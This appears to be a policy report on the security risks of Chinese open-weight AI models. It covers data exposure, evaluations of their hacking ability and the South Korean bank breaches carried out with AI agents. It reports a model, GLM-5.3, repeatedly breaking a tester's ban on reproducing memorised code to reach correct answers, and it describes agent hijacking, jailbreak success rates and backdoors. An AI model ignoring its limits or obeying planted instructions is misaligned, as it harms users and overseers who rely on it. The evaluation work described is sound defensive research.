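# Chinese open-weight AI models: the shared security risks and how allied governments can respond together

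## Open-weight models and why their risks cross borders

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies have published most of the strongest ones since January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a model called R1. Developers worldwide now build on these models. Many work in the United States or in allied countries, chiefly the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence group (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), the EU and NATO states, Japan and South Korea. The models are cheap and often very good, but they raise quite different kinds of security concerns, from business data ending up on servers in China to hackers running a capable model unmonitored. Each concern matters more for some uses of a model than for others, and a single government's ability to address it depends on which country is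 harmed.

### Weights, open and closed

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model answers, so anyone with the weights file has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private or shares it only with licensed hosts. Everyone else can send requests and read the answers, which is how people use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models. The developer of an open-weight model makes the file public.

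People often call these models "open source", though the term implies that developers release more than the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that few developers also publish their training data and code. Without these, a user can run and alter a model but cannot retrace how it came to answer as it does, which makes it harder to check for hidden behaviour.

### Three ways of using a Chinese model

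A small accountancy firm in Rotterdam that wants a model to summarise a client's contract can most easily use DeepSeek's app or connect its own software to DeepSeek's programming interface (API). Both are hosted services, meaning that the model runs on someone else's computers, which receive the user's data. The firm therefore sends the contract to servers in China, usually with other information. An API request carries the question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words at a time for DeepSeek's V3 model, according to Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*.

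The firm can also download the weights and run them on a server in its own office. The contract then stays in the building, and DeepSeek receives nothing. Few accounting firms own suitable hardware, so the firm might instead rent the same model from a cloud company in Frankfurt. The contract then goes to Frankfurt, and the firm has to trust the cloud company with it.

The firm might also buy contract-review software from a vendor that took one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained it further on legal documents. This is a derivative model, meaning one made by further training or altering another model's weights. The contract goes to wherever the vendor runs the model, and Alibaba need never see it. But flaws in the original weights may have survived the extra training, and the accountants may not know that the software uses a Chinese model. Large public projects can also build derivatives.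 Meinhardt and colleagues report that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model.

Fedasiuk notes that several American developers have built DeepSeek or Qwen into their applications by sending each request to the model provider's servers in China. To customers, such a product looks the same as one that runs on a local copy. Buyers therefore need to know whose computers run the model as well as whether it is Chinese.

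A model can also go from closed to open-weight within two weeks. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it offered the model only through its own service and promised to release the weights in early November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). From then on, people could use the model without sending Moonshot anything.

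### R1 and the models that followed

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long intermediate working before it answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it. DeepSeek started from an existing model, V3, and set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem. The training scored each attempt for correctness and format, then adjusted the weights to make attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Nobody supplied worked examples of good reasoning at this stage. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The output of this experimental version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to make R1.

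DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including resale. It also released smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which could run on far more modest machines. DeepSeek made these by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The origin of some of R1's own training data remains in dispute. Investors had not expected a Chinese start-up, working under American controls on chip exports, to come so close to the leading American laboratories, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that R1 and V3 appealed to users because the models were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where better ones existed.

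In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). DeepSeek, which has since moved on to its V4 series, is one of more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish strong models.

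Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops Qwen, the broadest family, with models ranging from ones small enough for a phone to very large ones. Alibaba says it had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). GLM comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot's Kimi models are at the large end of the size range. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day it took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a closely watched leaderboard for web-interface coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS. K3.1 Pro came even closer to the closed models overall. At its launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus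 5.5, and Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. These scores come from one index in one week, and rankings at this level change from month to month.

### How many people use them

The most careful public count of downloads is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million, and European models 163 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

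Newer download figures are higher. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, cites an August Hugging Face report that gives Qwen about 2.045 billion downloads on that site in 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's own figure is 3 billion, which Rai describes as a six-month total and CCPIT as a cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative reading seems more likely because Qwen already had several hundred million downloads before 2026.

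Lambert and Brand count any request to the server that holds a model's files as a download. A developer's automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a model once and serves ten thousand employees from its own copy adds one. Automated traffic inflates the totals, especially for small models, while the use of private copies, cloud companies' stored copies and other download sites lowers them. Lambert and Brand still trust the broad trend because the other usage data they could find moved in the same direction.

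Model size matters more for security. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Across all models on Hugging Face, including many old and specialised ones, those above 100 billion parameters account for about 1% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's August report. Qwen's enormous lead is therefore mostly in small, useful and fairly harmless models. That lead is decent evidence of what developers build on, but it is a poor guide to how many people run the flagship models that worry security agencies.

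Derivative counts are better evidence of dependence, because someone had to make each derivative. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026.

Data on actual use comes mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models and counts the tokens (word fragments) they process. In the week that ended on 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. The nine most-used models included six Chinese ones, which processed 111 trillion of these tokens, and three American ones, which processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries processed 78% of tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed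 models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Customers seem to use cheap open models for bulk work and pay more for closed models to do the rest.

OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own services, the large cloud platforms and all private installations. Its token totals also don't show whether a Chinese company or an American host ran the model, so they can't be used to judge where the data went. No public count will include the cases that matter most to a security service, such as a copy inside a foreign ministry or on a machine rented by an attacker.

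### Publication is permanent and worldwide

If people misuse a closed model, its developer can strengthen the safeguards (the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests), close the offenders' accounts or withdraw the model. Governments also have some control over it. Rai mentions that a ban briefly cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

Once weights are published, nobody can withdraw or fix them for every user. The licences let anyone pass copies on, and Fedasiuk finds DeepSeek and Qwen on dozens of mirrors and third-party platforms. If DeepSeek and Hugging Face both deleted a model, copies on private disks would still work. A developer can publish a safer version, but only users who want it will download it, and anyone with some skill can train the safeguards out of the old one.

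The release is also available everywhere at once. Anyone can download a file from a public website as easily in Minsk as in Munich, without a border check or an export licence. Hardware slows the spread somewhat. Even with each weight stored in half a byte, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has, so companies, states and well-funded criminals can run a model this large before hobbyists can. But people can rent the machines, and R1's small distilled versions showed that part of a large model's ability can soon run on cheap computers.

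Permanence is also much of what attracts legitimate users. A hospital that holds its own copy keeps its patients' records in house, and no supplier can raise the price, change the model or cut off access. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights. Any measure that made publication reversible would also remove these benefits.

### Whose problem is it?

Fedasiuk sorts the dangers to the United States into tampering with the AI supply chain, intelligence collection, help for malicious actors, and economic displacement. Sorting them by whether the harm falls in the country where the model is used is more useful for deciding what governments need to do together.

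For data collection it mostly is. When the Rotterdam firm sends a contract to China, the firm and its client bear the loss, and the Dutch government can reduce such losses with its own rules whatever France does. Much the same holds for politically slanted answers and for reliance on a Chinese supplier. Help for attackers works the other way round. Someone in one country runs a private copy and breaks into a hospital in another, and the hospital is no safer if its own government has banned every Chinese model. (How much the models really add to an attacker's ability is a matter for measurement.)

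Some harms start in one country and spread to others. A hidden flaw in a model that a software supplier uses can hurt the supplier's customers abroad, and an official who pastes a partner country's intelligence into a Chinese chatbot exposes that country. As allies share more secrets, networks and suppliers, fewer harms stay within one country.

When harms cross borders, protection depends on how different countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described three possibilities in his 1983 paper *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. Suppose that countries make efforts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and all enjoy the resulting protection $X$. In the textbook case the efforts add up, $X = x_1 + \dots + x_n$, as when colleagues collect for a leaving present and every euro counts the same. In a weakest-link case only the smallest effort matters, $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, as when neighbours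 along a river each maintain a stretch of dike and the water comes in at the lowest point. In a best-shot case only the largest effort matters, $X = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, as when a group of lost walkers needs just one person who can read the map.

The incentives also differ. Hirshleifer showed that people neglect the common good less when protection depends on the weakest link than when it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, because anyone who does too little lowers their own protection along with everyone else's. They neglect it most when protection depends on the single best effort, because each can hope that someone else will make it.

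Patching software flaws is close to a weakest-link effort among countries with connected networks, because an intruder who enters through one country's unpatched system can move on to the others. Testing models is closer to a best-shot effort, because published weights are the same everywhere and one thorough test can serve every government that sees the results. Controls on chip supplies start as a summed effort, because each withheld shipment leaves Chinese developers with less computing power. They become a weakest-link effort once one country is able and willing to sell what the others withhold.

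## How downloadable models spread the ability to attack

To break into a company's network and steal data, an intruder has to find a weakness, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), move from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable, and get the data out. People used to spend years learning these skills or hire someone who had. AI models can now do much of this work, and a downloadable model makes that help available even to people whom no AI company would knowingly accept as customers.

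### From download to attack

Suppose someone with little training wants to hack into a regional hospital's network. To use a closed model, they would need an account. Attackers sometimes get past a developer's checks, but every request leaves a record with the developer, which has reason to check it.

Once an attacker copies a model's weights to a rented machine, the developer can't see what the model does there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that monitoring, automatic filters and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and one person who knows how to undo that training can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

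A language model on its own only writes text. It needs an agent program to attack anything. The program runs the commands the model writes and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. Some of these programs are free too. The attacker names a target, and the agent makes the many small attempts that a specialist once made by hand.

Downloadable models give novices skills they lack, but they also help skilled, established gangs get more work done. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe describes cybercrime as an economy with its own brokers, payment systems and weapons markets, in which no single task holds most groups back. Saxe expects privately run models to help with many tasks at once, so that one person can supervise whole teams of hacking agents.

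How much either of them gets depends on how good the downloadable models are.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. If an open-weight model comes out on date $t_o$ and scores $c_o$ on some test, its lag is

$$L = t_o - \min\{\,t_j : c_j \ge c_o\,\}$$

where $t_j$ and $c_j$ are the release dates and scores of the closed models. In other words, one finds the first closed model that did at least as well and counts the months since its release. During those months, anyone who wants that level of ability has to get it through a developer.

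AISI measured how far two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lagged behind closed ones. Each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, which for GLM-5.2 was June 2026. The first test has 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, eight normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

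The second test is closer to a real break-in. AISI's experts built simulated networks with planted weaknesses, which the models had to work through alone. In one network, called The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI's overall estimate of a four to seven month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but somewhat understates the lag for V4-Pro.

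AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed, though each range is based on only a few models. AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It is also unclear from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task.

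The simulated networks also had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and a determined attacker might get a little more from them. AISI also warns against projecting the result forward. In April 2026, two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and its July study couldn't show how soon open-weight models would follow.

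The difference in cost was much larger than the difference in skill. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ, but the gap would still be wide even if these estimates were well off. An attacker who can try a thousand poorly defended targets may get more from a cheap model than from an expensive one, even if the cheap model fails much more often.

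CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result. It found the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

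During the two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics replied that such protections are harder to enforce after release. Screening and monitoring run on the host's computers, alongside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

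Three outside assessments followed, and Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model. CAISI published its findings on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic published its tests twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3's success rate of about 12% is enough for an attacker who can run repeated attempts overnight.

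Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's models a year earlier.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and gains if customers and governments see free rivals as dangerous, so CAISI, which sells nothing, deserves more weight. Anthropic's commercial interest is less of a reason to doubt the exploit counts, because they are unflattering to the company. By those counts, a free downloadable model is almost level with one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and could have prepared its own models for them.

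*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the hardest tests, which the security firm Irregular ran. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents, each of which required it to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. The model never refused. It completed three scenarios at least once and failed the other ten every time. In the three it completed, it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal systems, coordinated work across several machines and took the target data. Irregular had never seen an open-weight model do so well.

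A separate test by Irregular gives some reason to discount high scores for finding flaws. The researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that they examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what someone has changed. It can't do this for a real flaw that has been in the program from the start, or for software it has never seen, such as a bank's private code. In some runs, though, memory only supported a finding that the model had already made, and Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

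### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. It estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber ability. The lags in the other assessments range from about four months to more than eight. Some of the figures in this table come from the testers, and the rest are the gaps between the release dates of models that performed similarly.

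| Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in general ability | 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 in building exploits | 4 to 5 months |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 in multistage attacks | more than 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models in general ability | 4 months on average |
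| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary largely because they measure tasks of different lengths. Open-weight models are closest on short, self-contained tasks and further behind when they must follow a plan for hours. GPT-5.2 was the first closed model that Irregular saw carry out its multistage attacks, in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The short-task figures are more relevant to a country worried about amateurs exploiting well-known flaws, and the long-task figures to one worried about long intrusions into its power grid.

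How far behind open-weight models appear also depends on how tests are combined. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits, and tracked the trend over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. A jump like this immediately makes every open-weight model look further behind, even though none has got worse. On the old trend, models would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until around November 2026, but GLM-5.3 came close in August, at least on Anthropic's exploit test.

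The measured lag also depends on the day chosen. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking when it came out in mid-June. If no better open-weight model had appeared before GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, people who relied on downloads would by then have been using an ability more than six months old. Averaging the lag over the whole period therefore gives a higher figure than measuring it on release day, even with the same models and tests.

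All these estimates also compare what models can do without safeguards. When CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary users get those models with safeguards on, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. An attacker who couldn't get an unguarded closed model therefore gains a new ability on the day an open-weight model with that ability is released, even if closed models already had it. Defenders can use the lag to prepare, and it seems safer to plan for four months than for eight.

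### The South Korean breaches

A series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September 2026. Two weeks later, the Financial Services Commission, which regulates the sector, counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms include four banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin, BNK Busan and Hana), several savings banks and two cryptocurrency businesses. The records contained names, contact details and resident registration numbers, which South Koreans use as proof of identity. The regulator found no evidence that the intruders had obtained account or card numbers.

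Customers were alarmed anyway. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. Deposit balances change for many reasons, so the breaches may account for only part of the fall.

Most of what is known about the method comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October. Its investigators traced the attacks they studied to one internet address. They found that the attacker had left files publicly readable there and on a second server in Hong Kong, including records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), the files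 showed that the attacker had used ARTEX, an agent program for testing a network's defences. A Chinese security engineer had published ARTEX earlier in the year. It has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one of their choice.

This attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. In other sessions, the attacker used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. Several reports say the attacker also asked Claude where to sell Korean data. Since Claude Code can evidently run other companies' models, a Claude Code session isn't by itself proof that a Claude model gave the answers.

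CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the attacker had asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old in Guangdong, in southern China. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told journalists he knew nothing of the matter, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case (Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*, 2026). None of this evidence points to the Chinese state. The police were still examining whether one person or an organised group was responsible (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026). The regulator had also not established whether the same attackers hit all 16 firms.

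In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says AI enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do "all of it." The tools found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, an old technique that tricks a website into passing the attacker's commands to its database. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, also concluded that people can now hack easily without specialised skills. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but its account is based on the attacker's own files.

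Meyers blamed the banks' poor security as much as AI. The intruder got into one bank through a service that let brokers check on loan applications and into another through a system for employees' mobile work, but did not reach the core banking systems. When the regulator inspected 555 financial firms, it found deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. A novice with a cheap model could get in without near-frontier hacking ability. For targets like these, the lag between open and closed models hardly matters, because older models are already good enough.

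The case is weaker evidence about open weights in particular. Published accounts of the investigation name the DeepSeek model but not the computer that ran it. If the attacker ran a private copy, the breaches followed the chain from download to attack quite closely. If the attacker sent requests to DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have seen them, and the attack did not depend on published weights. ARTEX also works with ChatGPT and Claude, so the attacker might have succeeded with a closed model, though at a higher price and with more risk of losing the account.

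The case does show how little a national ban helps against attackers abroad. The attacker was apparently in China, worked through a server in Hong Kong and combined Chinese and American tools.

Blanco recounts that the day before CrowdStrike's report, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. The Korean files complicate his argument without refuting it. They place GLM-5.3 among the attacker's tools, but the attacker used DeepSeek's model for most of the work.

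Other cases involve spies who already had the skills to attack, so the models' main contribution was probably speed and volume. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), from late October, describes a group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state operators who used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. They attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and prepared phishing against American government bodies.

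### Biological and chemical weapons

AISI warns that its hacking results support no conclusions about other dangers. There is much less evidence on biological and chemical misuse. It comes mainly from question-and-answer tests and a few laboratory trials, and there is no well-documented series of attacks like the Korean one. This misuse is also harder to study, because making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas an exploit written by a model can be tested on a computer within seconds. Researchers also have good reason not to publish everything they find.

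The best-known claim about a Chinese model comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He told the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding hard-to-find information about biological weapons. He added that such models were not yet truly dangerous in this respect. Anthropic gave few details, and it has a commercial interest here too.

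Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology, to estimate what a bad actor could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

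These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but are weak evidence about those of late 2026. Governments have reasonable measurements of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. They would have to make a similar decision about biology and chemistry with much less evidence, and the harm could be far larger.

### What defenders gain

Z.ai defended the release of GLM-5.3 by arguing that whoever can find a flaw can also fix it. It said that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. A capable model greatly helped defenders in Anthropic's programme, where selected teams with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

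The privacy of a downloaded model matters a good deal for this work, because a bank that searches its systems for weaknesses produces a list that would be valuable to attackers. South Korean rules keep parts of financial firms' networks separate from the internet. After the breaches, the authorities considered easing these rules so that banks could use AI for defence. A model that runs inside the separated network might give banks some of the same help without connecting that network to the internet.

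A cheap model would also have helped with the gap that Meyers described, in which some firms tested their central banking systems but neglected the ones for employees and brokers. It would have helped less with the missing updates, because somebody had already found the flaw and written the repair, but the firm had not installed it. An attacker needs only one way in and can use it the same day, while a defender has to test each repair and install it everywhere without interrupting the business.

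Defenders also need a model that reliably follows instructions. When Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably such a model stays within its limits before giving it wider access. A bank would need to do this before giving GLM-5.3 access to live accounts, but a thief has much less to lose if the model breaks something.

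How a model is released affects who benefits first. Anthropic's selected defenders had Mythos Preview for nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, while Z.ai's partners got GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. Small teams outside Anthropic's programme got nothing from its head start, so the open release probably helped them most. They also have the fewest people to fix the flaws a model finds.

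## Flaws, political slant and hidden triggers inside the models

Downloaded models can also put people who use them for legitimate work at risk. An agent that handles a firm's email might follow instructions in a stranger's message, or code the model wrote might contain a security flaw that an intruder later finds. How much governments should worry depends partly on whether someone put these faults there on purpose.

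### Carelessness, censorship and sabotage

If a model writes insecure code because its developer was careless, the flaws should appear whatever the code is for. They should become rarer when the developer works harder on security, and models from careless companies in other countries should produce them too.

If the censorship is deliberate, it should follow the subjects that the Chinese government restricts, and a rule should explain it. Chinese regulations do require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, adds that AI companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and register each service before its public launch. By November 2025, 611 services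 had registered.

Sabotage would mean somebody trained the model to harm its users. The most likely tool is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Good evidence would be a trigger that reliably causes harm useful to an attacker, while almost identical prompts do not. Even that wouldn't identify the culprit, because outsiders can plant backdoors in other people's models. To prove that the developer did it, investigators would probably need its training data, its internal messages or a witness.

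### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The best-known figures come from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

One set of CAISI's tests covered agent hijacking, which it describes as planting malicious instructions in data that an AI agent may read, so that the agent does something harmful. Hijacking works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and has to learn which parts to obey. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling an accountant's agent to forward a client's bank details. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of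 the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models.

CAISI also tried jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Criminals can exploit this, but it is also a risk for companies that use the model on a customer help page, because any visitor may be able to make it produce dangerous text under the company's name.

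CAISI's third finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site.

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights, ran them itself, and took its jailbreak prompts from public sources (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Its tests therefore left out any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so testers must use them through a service, where the developer may have added such filters. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing between a private copy of R1 and a subscription to GPT-5, but less fair as a measure of how carefully each company trained its model.

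The announcement also gave sceptics grounds to question the results. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed American dominance and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's later work has not always supported that message. In 2025, it found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. Seven months later, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

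### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek's own safety tests of R1 support CAISI's main point. The company wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and ran them again. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
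|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 behind DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
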